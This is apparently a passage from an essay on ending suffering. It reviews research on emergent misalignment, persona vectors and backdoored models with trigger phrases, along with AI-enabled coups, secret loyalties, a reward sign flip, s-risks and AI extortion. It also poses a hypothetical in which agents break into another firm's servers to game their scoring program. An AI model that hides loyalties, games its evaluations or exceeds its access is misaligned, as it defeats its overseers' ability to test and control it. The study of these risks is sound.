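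Dictators have so far needed soldiers to shoot and clerks to keep records, and these people have sometimes refused. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, and those systems might then pass it on to the systems they help build. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, hack into military networks or design weapons.

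The usual deterrents fail when the prize is so large, which is a strong argument for institutional barriers. If a plotter gains 1,000 from a successful coup and loses 9 from a failed one, the detection threshold from the previous calculation rises to 99 per cent. No police force detects that many plots. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want to make coups harder to carry out. Developers would train AI systems to refuse to help with one, whoever gave the order. Independent auditors would look for secret loyalties, and several institutions would share access to the strongest systems. These measures would not eliminate malevolence, so people would have to maintain them for as long as anyone might want to seize power.

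### How easily a model turns malicious

If machines replaced the people who might have refused an order, the machines' characters would matter a great deal. Machines also allow experiments that would be unethical on people. Researchers can make a language model malicious, look for the malice inside it, remove it and see whether it comes back.

Jan Betley and colleagues did the first of these almost by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they describe fine-tuning GPT-4o, which means training the finished model further on a narrow task. They used 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. When they then asked the model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes recommended violence as a quick way to make money, told users to electrocute themselves, or said that humanity should be wiped out.

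A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how harmless and well-intentioned it was) and for coherence. Betley and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 for alignment. Of the answers to eight selected questions, 20 per cent were misaligned, compared with 6 per cent of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they trained a model on the same kind of code but had the user request it for a security course. The model seemed to have learned something about the intention behind the code.

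In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the effect in many other settings. They produced it by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance, and by rewarding a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. The reasoning model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona. The researchers suggest that models learn to imitate many kinds of character from their original training text, including malicious ones, and that training on bad advice strengthens the malicious characters because they are likely to give such advice.

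The largest replication is less alarming. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) scored more than a million responses and confirmed the result for GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, completed a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. After training on secure code, it wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it wrote that it would track the person down with a gun and make them beg for their life. The malice usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In 5 of the 7 runs where it appeared, stopping early could have prevented it while keeping at least nine-tenths of what the model had learned.

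Smaller models can still become misaligned, though. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on reckless advice, and it gave misaligned answers 27.7 per cent of the time. When the same model was trained on insecure code, the rate was only 1.8 to 5.2 per cent, and it was slightly higher, at 4.5 to 8.0 per cent, when the code was labelled as educational. So the comparison between the two kinds of code, which suggested that GPT-4o was responding to intention, doesn't give the same result in every model.

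A misaligned answer isn't always malicious. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on eight kinds of bad behaviour, including hostility to humans, deception, flattery and making things up. Models with almost the same overall rate often misbehaved in quite different ways. A rate of 20 per cent therefore doesn't mean that a fifth of a model's answers express a wish to harm people. None of these experiments shows that a model feels anything when it writes cruel things.

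### Finding malice in a model

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a more direct way to measure malice, using a model's internal activity. They instructed a model to be evil and recorded the numbers passing through one of its layers while it answered, then repeated this with instructions to be harmless. Subtracting the harmless average from the evil one gives a vector that represents evil. Adding this vector while the model writes makes its answers more malicious, and subtracting it makes them less so. They did the same for flattery and for making things up, in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. When they fine-tuned the models, how far each moved along a vector correlated with how strongly it showed the corresponding trait, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97.

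Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, found that the direction for evil forms within the first 0.22 per cent of the original training of the model OLMo-3. When they sorted the model's evil answers by Baumeister's four roots of evil, they found that sadism became more common as training went on. Later safety training weakened the direction but didn't erase it, and adding an early version of the direction still made the finished model more malicious. In a second model, early versions of the direction had almost no effect after safety training.

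Safety training can also make malice hard to induce. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that adding a vector for an antisocial trait raised a model's score only from 7.7 to 12.6 out of 100, whereas a vector for carelessness raised its score by 81 points. Nadaf had more success with four directions for recklessness, which he found in an ordinary model before any harmful training. Adding them made up to 45.4 per cent of the model's answers misaligned, while adding random directions had no effect.

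These directions can serve as an early warning. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature for what they call a "toxic persona", which perfectly separated the misaligned models they examined from the others. It became more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, even though the model still gave no misaligned answers in their tests. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to track seven such traits throughout fine-tuning. No test of human character is nearly as good, because nobody can compare a candidate's brain with a copy from before he became cruel.

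Asking a model about itself is less reliable. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), which covers one model fine-tuned on six datasets, reports that how accurately a misaligned model describes itself depends on the data that misaligned it. Questionnaires that ask people about their own dark traits have much the same weakness.

The internal methods have had an easy test so far. Wang and colleagues point out that they already knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for, and that it was easy to provoke. Betley and colleagues trained a model that became malicious only when a trigger phrase appeared, so anyone who tested it without the phrase would have thought it safe. Someone building a secret loyalty into a model would presumably hide it at least as well.

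### Does removal survive retraining?

The malicious behaviour is surprisingly easy to remove at first. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent. A similar amount of good health advice, though unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5 per cent. Changing the model's internal activity as it writes can also help. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that this raised a misaligned model's score on an honesty test from 46.2 to 79.4 per cent.

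It is much less clear that such treatment removes anything. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and the second round of risky advice hardly affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths equal, the second round misaligned the model again. They tested only one model, mainly on financial advice.

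Nadaf tried to remove the malice more thoroughly. Blocking the four directions throughout the harmful training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking random directions did nothing. But the model also failed to learn the reckless advice it was being trained on, so the block may have stopped it from learning any bad character. When Nadaf waited until after training to block the directions, this removed only about a third of the misalignment. Editing the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, did no better. When he edited the directions out and then looked for them again, about 97 per cent of what he found lay in the space he had just cleared, and making the model malicious took no larger push than before.

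A related restriction reduced misalignment slightly, but also made the model much worse at writing as a competent villain on request. This resembles Harris's point that good and bad conduct draw on the same dispositions. It is also a practical drawback, because a guard that can't imagine how a malicious person thinks may be bad at catching one.

Prevention during training can also have unintended effects. Chen and colleagues proposed adding an unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning, so that the model doesn't need to learn the trait, and then removing it. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tried this for flattery and for making things up, but not for malice. Even at the greatest strength, models kept at least 70 per cent of the tendency to make things up. The treatment had a far larger effect on the models' willingness to obey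 harmful requests, which it wasn't meant to change. In one model, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 72.3 to 4.4 per cent, but when they treated another model for flattery, the share rose from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent.

Models can also change without retraining. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that they drift from their usual helpful character when users reveal emotional distress or press them to reflect on their own nature, and stay closer to it during practical tasks.

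AI systems have an advantage over a human population in that nobody has to raise new generations of them. A developer could test one model for years and then run exact copies of it, without the variation that mutations and bad childhoods cause in people. But the copies would stay the same only as long as nobody retrained them, and Betley and colleagues turned GPT-4o malicious by training it on just 6,000 examples. A painless world that relied on AI guards would have to control who could change their weights and keep checking that nobody had tampered with them.

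## Deliberately engineered suffering and advanced AI

Anyone who took control of the AIs guarding a painless world could create suffering worse than any that was abolished. Researchers can abolish suffering only by first learning how it works, and the same knowledge could help someone intensify it. Pearce himself warns in a Quora answer that mastery of the pleasure-pain axis could end suffering but could also let people create suffering beyond the human range. Hyperpain is hypothetical suffering of this kind, more intense than any that evolved nervous systems produce.

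### Turning the thermostat down

Pearce's plan requires knowing the exact physical conditions for suffering, and anyone who knows them knows how to cause suffering as well as how to prevent it. In HedWeb's *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2025), Pearce compares the hedonic set-point to a thermostat, which can be set high or low. He wants to set it high, but whoever controls it later could lower it.

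People with two broken copies of the gene SCN9A feel no pain. In 2004, Yang and colleagues reported that other mutations in the same gene cause inherited erythromelalgia, a disease that brings attacks of burning pain in the feet and hands. Anyone who studies the gene to prevent pain will learn about both kinds of mutation.

However, disabling a gene takes far less understanding than building a mind that suffers more than any before it, so a society that only wanted to stop pain might never learn how to intensify it. Pearce also wants to raise experience to between +70 and +100 on his schematic scale, well outside its evolved limits. The mirror image of +100 is -100, ten times as far below zero as anyone goes today. His more ambitious version of abolition therefore probably carries more risk that people will learn how to intensify suffering.

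Evolved pain may have a rough upper limit because pain exists to make animals avoid damage. Once it is strong enough to make an animal drop everything else, stronger pain adds no benefit and can stop the animal from escaping predators. A designer who didn't need the victim to survive or do anything useful would have no reason to keep to that limit. In a chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses*, Pearce (2012) argues that design can "leap across" gaps that natural selection can't, because selection needs every intermediate form to be good at reproducing. He expects what lies beyond the gaps to be glorious. But his argument implies only that designers can reach more kinds of mind than evolution can, and some of those minds could be miserable.

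People might also build such minds for profit. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* points out that very intense suffering seems to have helped animals compete. It suggests that if such suffering still helps in a competitive future, beings designed for maximum motivation might suffer as intensely as possible. This assumes that agony motivates better than any painless alternative, which nobody has shown.

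How bad hyperpain could be depends partly on whether pleasure and pain have matching limits. In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman said that, by symmetry, he expected the most pleasure that matter could produce per unit of energy to equal the most pain. The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that he gives no reason to assume symmetry. It adds that the most energy-efficient pleasure may not be the most intense, and could be extremely faint. Followers of Epicurus hold that pleasure can't go beyond the complete absence of pain. If they are right, Pearce's +100 is impossible, though -100 might still be possible.

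Nobody knows whether hyperpain is possible, and running an experiment to find out would be indefensible. But anyone confident that engineers can raise pleasure far above its evolved maximum can't easily rule out that they could do the same with pain.

### Incidental, natural and agential s-risks

Even without hyperpain, ordinary pain would be catastrophic if it affected enough minds. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), the text of a talk, ranks risks by how many individuals they affect and how badly. A fatal car crash ends one person's life, while lifelong torture with no chance of escape is arguably worse than death. S-risks involve suffering that severe for an enormous number of victims.

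Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. If one in a billion of them were in torment, there would be 10^16 victims, nearly 100,000 times as many as all the people who have ever lived. The estimate assumes that computers can run minds, which Pearce denies.

Tobias Baumann, who co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, sorts s-risks by cause in *A Typology of S-Risks* (2018). Incidental s-risks are by-products of other things people or machines want, as factory farming is a by-product of the demand for cheap meat. Natural s-risks need no agent, and his main example is wild animal suffering, on Earth or other planets. In an agential s-risk, an agent causes suffering on purpose.

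The same division applies to smaller relapses. If a mutation restored pain and spread, the cause would be natural. If a company sold copies of brains that could suffer, because painless ones took longer to develop, the suffering would be incidental. If a sadist used gene editing to restore pain, the cause would be agential.

Sotala and Gloor focus on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It could prevent suffering that competition or cruelty would otherwise cause, but it could also cause suffering in three ways. It might build worker programs that feel pain because pain makes them work well. It might run simulations of conscious beings for research or blackmail, which Bostrom calls mind crime. Or it might pursue a goal close to human values but with a disastrous flaw. Suffering workers are an incidental s-risk. Mind crime is incidental if the simulations are for research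 and agential if they are for blackmail.

They also distinguish outcomes by what the suffering is compared with. In an astronomical suffering outcome, only a fraction of the population may suffer, but the population is so large that their suffering exceeds all that has occurred on Earth. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, lives filled mostly with suffering outnumber mostly happy ones over all of history. Classical utilitarians, who weigh happiness and suffering equally, might accept an astronomical suffering outcome if it came with even more happiness. Pearce, a negative utilitarian, wouldn't, because he gives priority to reducing suffering and believes no amount of joy could justify one child's torment.

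### Sadism and retribution

Sadists have so far been limited because victims die, helpers talk or lose their nerve, and neighbours notice. Advanced AI could remove all these limits for someone who controlled it, since machines could keep victims alive, carry out any order and guard the premises.

Sotala and Gloor accept that active sadism may be fairly rare today, but they point out that many societies have treated cruelty as entertainment, as when Roman crowds watched gladiators who had not volunteered. They also mention the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which punished members for "impure thoughts" with rituals that amounted to torture, so a group can organise itself around cruelty even in a peaceful country.

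One of their examples involves hardly any malice. Computer game players routinely kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents. If the makers of a future game gave those characters real feelings to make them more convincing, many ordinary players could cause suffering on a huge scale. Some would do so without knowing it, but anyone who knew and preferred real fear to imitation fear would be causing it deliberately, even if they were gentle with people outside the game.

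Advanced technology could make retribution last longer than it can now. A life sentence ends when the prisoner dies, so even the harshest legal systems impose finite punishments. If people stopped ageing, as Pearce expects, and a court sentenced someone to suffer for life, the sentence might never end. Some retributivists would be horrified, because they think punishment should be in proportion to the crime. But in the survey on fanaticism, many of the people who said they would create hell also chose "forever" as the length of the punishment.

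### Threats

An agent that doesn't care about suffering might still inflict it to influence someone who does. Sotala and Gloor describe a superintelligence that comes into conflict with another actor and creates large numbers of suffering minds as a form of extortion. This works better the more the other actor cares about suffering, so a civilisation that had abolished suffering and treated even minor pain as an emergency would be especially vulnerable.

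A simple model shows how bad the incentives could be. Suppose a concession is worth g to the threatener, and carrying out a threat costs it k. If a fraction r of targets give in, and the threatener always carries out its threats against the others to keep its reputation, it gains on average when

r × g > (1 − r) × k, or r > k / (g + k).

If g = 99 and k = 1, a threatener gains on average when more than 1 target in 100 gives in. If 2 in 100 gave in, the threatener would gain overall even after carrying out the other 98 threats. If torture took fewer resources, k would be lower and even fewer targets would need to give in.

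Never giving in makes threats pointless if the threatener knows that r is zero. Governments that refuse to pay ransoms rely on this reasoning. But such a policy is hard to make convincing when the victims are innocent and numerous, and a threatener who wrongly expects the target to give in may carry out the threat anyway. The policy also does not deter someone who would enjoy carrying out the threat.

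### The near miss

An AI system could create a hell without anyone intending it to. Most mistakes in a system's goals would probably produce a world that people consider worthless instead. A system that valued only paperclips, for example, would have no more reason to create misery than joy. The worst results are more likely when designers nearly succeed in giving a system human values.

Suppose designers build an AI system to maximise a function V, which scores a flourishing world at +100, an empty one at 0 and a world of torment at -100. If a stray minus sign makes the system maximise -V instead, it will try to bring about the world of torment, because -(-100) is +100. The designers have already done the hard part of specifying that world by describing in detail what people find unbearable. The same fault in a system designed to maximise the number of paperclips would only make it try to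 get rid of them.

Such an error has happened on a small scale. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes how researchers at OpenAI trained a version of the language model GPT-2 to write text that people rated highly. While tidying their code, they introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed a penalty that kept the model's writing close to normal English, and with both reversed the text stayed fluent. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

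The incident is good evidence that an ordinary programming mistake can reverse a system's goal without making the system incompetent, but poor evidence that such a mistake would lead to a hell. The model could only write text, and anyone who read a page of its output could see that something was wrong. A fully reversed system would probably fail its first test, but a reversal would be harder to catch if it happened after release or affected only untested situations. Training GPT-4o on insecure code, which turned it malicious, was also a narrow change with a broad and unexpected effect.

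An AI whose values are close to human ones can also go wrong, even without a sign flip. Sotala and Gloor mention that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would give women improper sexual dreams. An AI that learned its values from the historical record could give too much weight to propriety and too little to pain. If it learned them from surveys, it would find a sizeable minority in favour of hell, and it might create a small one if it tried to give every group something it wanted.

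A near miss of this kind would be an agential s-risk without a malevolent agent. The system would aim to cause suffering, but its design need not include anything like hatred or enjoyment. Screening people for malevolence would not help prevent it.

### Could a computer suffer?

Pearce thinks no computer of the present kind could be a victim, because its separate parts could never form one unified mind. He pointed out to Raal that 330 million Americans are each conscious and constantly exchange information, yet hardly anyone believes the United States itself is conscious.

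In Pearce and Joy, Pearce imagines a computer in which a speck of experience replaces each 1 and 0. The program would run exactly as before, and he argues that the specks would stay separate however fast or complicated it was, so there would be no mind to suffer. He thinks brain cells avoid this separation by briefly sharing a single quantum state, which ordinary chips can't do.

Many physicists doubt that such states could matter in a brain. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that they would break down within about a ten-trillionth of a second, while nerve cells need at least a thousandth of a second to fire. Pearce accepts that the states would be short-lived but thinks they could still explain the unity of the mind. He proposes to settle the matter by looking for a pattern of quantum interference in nervous tissue that matches the structure of experience.

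Functionalists think that having a mind depends on how a system works, not what it is made of. The philosopher David Chalmers defended a version of this in 1995 with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace someone's brain cells one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person would go on talking and behaving as before. If the chips couldn't support experience, the person's experience would either vanish suddenly when the surgeons replaced one particular cell, or fade while the person sincerely reported that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both implausible, so he concludes that the experience would remain. Pearce told Raal that a faithful replica of a brain would be conscious, but he doubts that ordinary computing could produce one.

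Chalmers's argument concerns a copy of a brain, and little of it applies to present AI systems, which work quite differently. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues assessed several AI systems against the leading scientific theories of consciousness. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of that time, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one. Even a conscious system might not suffer. Pearce observes that the most intense human experiences, such as agony and panic, are evolutionarily primitive and have little to do with logic or language. This is a reason not to infer suffering from intelligence, but it also means a fairly simple program might suffer if programs can suffer at all.

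If Pearce is right, an engineered hell would need living brains, or perhaps some exotic quantum device. Living brains need oxygen and food, take years to grow, and cannot be copied like files, so inspectors would know roughly what to look for. A computer could still run such a hell, and Pearce warns that an unconscious superintelligence "could optimize the world for hedonium or dolorium" without understanding what it was doing. Hedonium and dolorium are hypothetical forms of matter arranged to maximize pleasure and suffering, respectively.

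If functionalism is true, any sufficiently powerful computer could run minds that suffer. Its owner could deliberately create one such mind and copy it a million times, in a building that might look from outside like any other data centre. If the copies ran at a thousand times normal speed, each would experience a century of suffering in just over five weeks.

Someone making threats could exploit uncertainty about whether digital minds can suffer. Suppose they threaten to run a simulation of a billion people in agony, and the target thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that those people would really feel it. The target might give in even if Pearce is right that nobody would suffer. Pearce himself writes in his HedWeb postings that people who don't believe in digital suffering need to make sure they aren't making a catastrophic moral error.

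### How likely is an engineered hell?

An agent could deliberately torment others on an astronomical scale only if it had the will to do it, control that nobody could effectively oppose, sufficient technology and victims able to suffer. The table multiplies three sets of guesses about these four conditions. Each guess assumes that the conditions above it already hold, and all the numbers are invented.

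| Condition | Low guess | Middle guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some agent has the will | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| It gains unopposed control | 1% | 10% | 20% |
| Its technology is sufficient | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Its victims can suffer | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| All four | about 1 in 200,000 | about 1 in 570 | about 1 in 35 |

The highest result is 5,760 times the lowest, although no individual guess varies by more than a factor of 20. The question about computers alone can change the result eightfold. Any single probability for engineered hells therefore mostly reflects a few guesses about things nobody has measured.

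Multiplying separate estimates of the will to torment others and the control needed to do it can also understate the risk, because people with malevolent traits often crave power. If 1 per cent of contenders want to torment others and 1 per cent of all contenders gain control, the chance that a given contender does both is 1 in 10,000 when the two are independent. It rises to 1 in 1,000 when those who want to torment others are ten times as likely as the average contender to gain control.

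A calculation that considers only sadists also leaves out other routes to a hell. A near miss can happen without anyone wanting suffering beforehand, and someone who makes threats may have no interest in suffering until it becomes useful. If sadism, retribution, threats and near misses each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a hell, the chance of at least one would be about 1 in 250. But the table also leaves out some reasons for hope. The agent might change its mind, or its equipment might fail before the suffering exceeded all that has occurred on Earth.

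### Hardly anyone wants this

Pearce expects people to end suffering if they have the means. In his HedWeb postings, he writes that humans can be extremely callous, but that most aren't malicious and are even weakly benevolent when it requires no sacrifice. Sotala and Gloor quote a similar view from Ben West, who thinks people are generally "not evil, just lazy". On that view, farmers would stop confining animals if growing meat from cells became cheaper.

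This is a good reason to expect less suffering where many people must agree before anything happens, but a weaker one where each person can act alone. Sotala and Gloor imagine a superintelligence whose creators tell it to give everyone alive a planet or a galaxy and never interfere. Nothing would then stop the few owners who wanted to torture others. A rule against torture, enforced in every galaxy, would remove most of that danger but also end the owners' independence.

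Shulman offers another reason for optimism. If advanced civilisations spend resources on producing as much pleasure or suffering as possible, even a weak preference for kindness should lead to more pleasure than suffering. That may well be true, but a favourable balance can still include a great deal of suffering. A universe with a thousand blissful galaxies and one hellish one would contain far more pleasure than suffering, but also more suffering than Earth ever has.

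### Harm without malice

An AI that is indifferent to people seems much more likely than one that aims to hurt them, because hardly any of the countless goals a system could have include causing suffering for its own sake. An indifferent system could still do a great deal of harm.

Suppose a developer tests a group of AI agents on hacking and uses a program to score them. The agents work out that another company's servers hold information about how the program works, so they break in to get it.

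These imaginary agents would attack the company because doing so was useful, even if they had no malice. A society therefore couldn't rely on its AI systems' lack of malice to keep it safe. But agents that break into computers to get a better score would have no reason to torture anyone.

An indifferent AI might still cause suffering deliberately, to make threats or to obey a cruel owner. But an AI that uses pain as a tool has no reason to cause more than the job requires, whereas one that aims at suffering would try to cause as much as it could. Suppose indifferent AI is a thousand times likelier than AI that aims at suffering, but would cause only one ten-thousandth as much. The expected suffering from AI that aims at suffering would then be ten times that from indifferent AI.

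### Tiny probabilities

That calculation should make people suspicious, because anyone can make an unlikely danger seem overwhelming by imagining a large enough harm. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* illustrates the problem with Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks Blaise Pascal for 100 dollars and promises to return an infinite amount tomorrow. The expected gain seems to favour paying, however unlikely the stranger is to keep his word, but most people would sensibly refuse.

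The Center for Reducing Suffering doesn't think this is a reason to ignore s-risks. The cases differ because nothing supports the stranger's promise, while each element of an engineered hell has some precedent, including sadistic rulers, extortion and a reversed reward. A risk of 1 in 570 wouldn't be tiny either, since people insure their houses against less likely events. But none of the precedents combines these elements, and the low guess in the table is far smaller than 1 in 570. The precedents justify taking the risk seriously, but they don't justify much confidence in any particular figure.

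The same reasoning can favour optimism. A participant in *AMA Tobias Baumann Center for Reducing Suffering*, an online question-and-answer session, argues that on many moral views a small chance of a future optimised for happiness accounts for most of the future's value. The reply is that people disagree about s-risks for both moral and factual reasons, and it mentions two ratios proposed by David Althaus. The E-ratio is how much happiness someone expects in the future compared with suffering, and the N-ratio is how much more weight they give to suffering than to happiness. If two people both have an E-ratio of 100, one with an N-ratio of 10 will think the future is good on balance, while one with an N-ratio of 1,000 will think it is bad.

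Since the probabilities are so uncertain, the easiest precautions to justify are those that require few resources or are useful anyway. For instance, developers have plenty of ordinary reasons to check for reversed goals. Giving up large and certain benefits based on the table's middle column would be much harder to justify.

### Surrogate goals and other safeguards

Baumann has proposed surrogate goals as a defence against threats. Designers would give an AI system an extra aversion to something harmless, such as the manufacture of a certain kind of brass disc, and make its aversion to one disc slightly stronger than its aversion to the torture of one person. Threatening to make discs would then be more effective than threatening to torture people. If negotiations failed, the threatener would carry out the threat by making discs, and nobody would be harmed.

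Threateners would have to believe that the system really minds the discs, or they would keep threatening people. The aversion also has to be about the right strength. If the system minded discs far more than torture, it would make larger concessions than before and attract more threats. Its human owners couldn't make themselves dread brass discs, so they would remain vulnerable to threats against people. A surrogate goal is also useless against sadists and retributivists, because they want the suffering itself.

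The same device might help with a near miss. Suppose the system's goal assigns -1.1 to each disc and -1 to each tortured person, and both take the same resources to produce. If an error reversed the whole goal, a disc would count for 1.1 and a tortured person for 1, so the system would make discs. The discs would offer no protection if the error reversed only the part of the goal about people.

Sotala and Gloor suggest giving an AI a simpler, less ambitious fallback goal that takes over if its main goal fails certain safety checks. People with different values would have to agree on the checks, and the fallback would have to start at the right moment. Sotala and Gloor also warn against making the reduction of suffering the fallback goal, because if there were several superintelligences, the others could create suffering to coerce the one trying to reduce it.

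Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed keeping the design of AI systems far from any design that would produce a hell. If a system never contains a complete description of human values, reversing its goal can't make it pursue the things people dread most. The system could still do many useful jobs, such as designing medicines. It would also be a poor target for extortion, because most of the things an extortionist could threaten would have no bearing on its goals.

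A system that guards the abolition of suffering needs some of the knowledge that Yudkowsky would leave out. Pearce suggests in his HedWeb postings that engineers with a sound theory of consciousness could build unconscious AI that reliably detects sentience and treats sentient beings well. To protect those beings from suffering, the AI would also need a concept of suffering, and a reversal of its goal could then be catastrophic. Engineers could reduce the danger by building a detector that detects suffering but can only raise an alarm. Somebody else would then need the power and enough time to respond.

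## How long a commitment against suffering could last

An alarm helps only if whoever hears it still wants to prevent suffering. Values change over time, so people might stop wanting this even in a society with no sadists and no mutations that restore pain. This value drift is hard to guard against because the people who would have to notice it are the ones whose values are changing.

### How values change

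A society's values can change without any individual changing their mind, because people die and their children think differently. In a painless world, 98 per cent of committed abolitionists' children might share the commitment, while 10 per cent of other people's children acquire it. Even if everyone is committed at first, the committed share falls until losses match gains, at

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.02) = 83 per cent.

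If only 1 per cent of children whose parents did not hold the commitment adopted it, the share of people holding it would eventually fall to 33 per cent, though the first half of that fall would take more than twenty generations.

It is unclear how much political change comes from ageing and death. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on how long future institutions could last, cites two conflicting views. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the succession of leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Anders Sandberg's analysis suggests that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, writes that once a society without ageing had run out of room, its population might hardly change. If Pearce is right that ageing will end, one cause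 of drift would become much weaker, but the others would remain.

One of them is the loss of living memory. Today the child of indifferent parents may start to care about suffering after watching a relative die in pain. A few centuries after abolition, she would have no such relative, and only the archives could persuade her. The share who come round would then be lower than the 10 per cent in the example above.

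Cultures also compete. If the members of one culture have more children than their neighbours, win more converts or conquer those neighbours, their values spread even if nobody finds the values convincing.

People can keep their values but act on them differently when circumstances change. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A painless society with a hostile neighbour might likewise reconsider living without fear. New technology also raises questions that earlier generations didn't answer. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that nobody can now work out what the Bible's authors would have thought about dilemmas that didn't exist in their time. If the founders of a painless world banned pain "in every animal", their successors would have to decide for themselves whether the ban covered computer programs.

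Finally, people can change their minds after careful thought. A philosopher in a painless world might decide that a friend's death ought to hurt, and convince her readers, without making a mistake that anyone could point out.

AI systems could drift for similar reasons. Developers replace them with new versions, and the systems encounter situations outside their training. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, people seem to store their values as a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. If AGI does the same, learning new facts could occasionally change its values.

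### Hanson on cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Our Big Oops* that competition between cultures no longer limits cultural drift. He says cultures stay suited to their surroundings only if there are many of them and the badly suited ones die out. But hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have become a few hundred national ones, and then a single elite culture. Health, wealth and peace now keep almost every culture alive, while activists change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival. Hanson thinks business practices still improve, because one firm can try something new alone. He worries more about norms that people can't easily change by themselves.

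Hanson predicts that population will fall and that innovation will stop in 50 to 100 years. Insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, would then take centuries to repopulate the world. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by someone who interviewed him, agrees that modern culture is badly adapted but doubts this forecast. Hanson relies partly on a model by the economist Charles Jones, who says his results aren't a forecast. Robert Boyd, who studies cultural evolution, thinks research institutions have made innovation less dependent on population. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. A reader in the online discussion *Trying to understand Hanson's cultural drift argument* suspects Hanson of assuming that innovation rises in proportion to population.

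The critics are right to distrust centuries-long forecasts, but drift could still be a problem if innovation continued. Hanson calls a culture adaptive if its members leave descendants, whether or not they are happy. Abolishing suffering is the kind of change he distrusts, because its supporters want it for moral reasons rather than because it would help them leave descendants.

A single world culture would make it easier to persuade everyone to give up suffering, but one change of fashion could then bring it back everywhere. Separate cultures would make a worldwide return of suffering less likely, but there would be more places where it could return.

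### Drift or progress?

Whether people call a change of values progress or drift usually depends on whether they approve of it. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, describes two theories of how values change. On the Random Walk Theory, values shift at random, and each generation thinks its own values are best because it judges by them. On the Arc of History Theory, values tend, slowly and with setbacks, towards what is objectively right.

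The philosopher Schwitzgebel suggests comparing many cultures over centuries or millennia. If the Arc of History Theory is true, cultures close to the right values should stay close, and the rest should move towards them. If values change at random, no value should be hard to leave.

The decline of slavery is weak evidence of a long-term moral trend, because the example was chosen after the outcome was known. Schwitzgebel imagines 26 values on which cultures can differ. If each moved up or down at random every century, an average of one or two would move in the same direction for five centuries in a row. Countries also copy one another, so a hundred countries that abolished slavery aren't a hundred independent tests.

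Neither theory guarantees that abolition would last. If values change at random, a commitment against suffering will probably change too. If values tend towards the truth, the commitment will last only if it is correct. If retributivists are right that the guilty deserve to suffer, moral progress would restore some suffering.

One standard depends less on the surrounding culture. Involuntary suffering is unwelcome to whoever undergoes it, so any relapse would create people with reason to object, whatever their neighbours believed. Something might still outweigh their objection, but a relapse would differ from a change in musical taste, which needn't hurt anyone.

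### Slavery and torture

France abolished slavery in its colonies in February 1794. The decree did not take effect in every colony, because Britain occupied Martinique and planters in the Indian Ocean colonies refused to apply it. In 1802, Napoleon Bonaparte's government restored slavery. French troops reimposed it in Guadeloupe after fighting people who had been free for eight years. In Saint-Domingue, the former slaves' own army defeated the French, and the colony became independent as Haiti in 1804. France abolished slavery in its remaining colonies in 1848, and that abolition has lasted.

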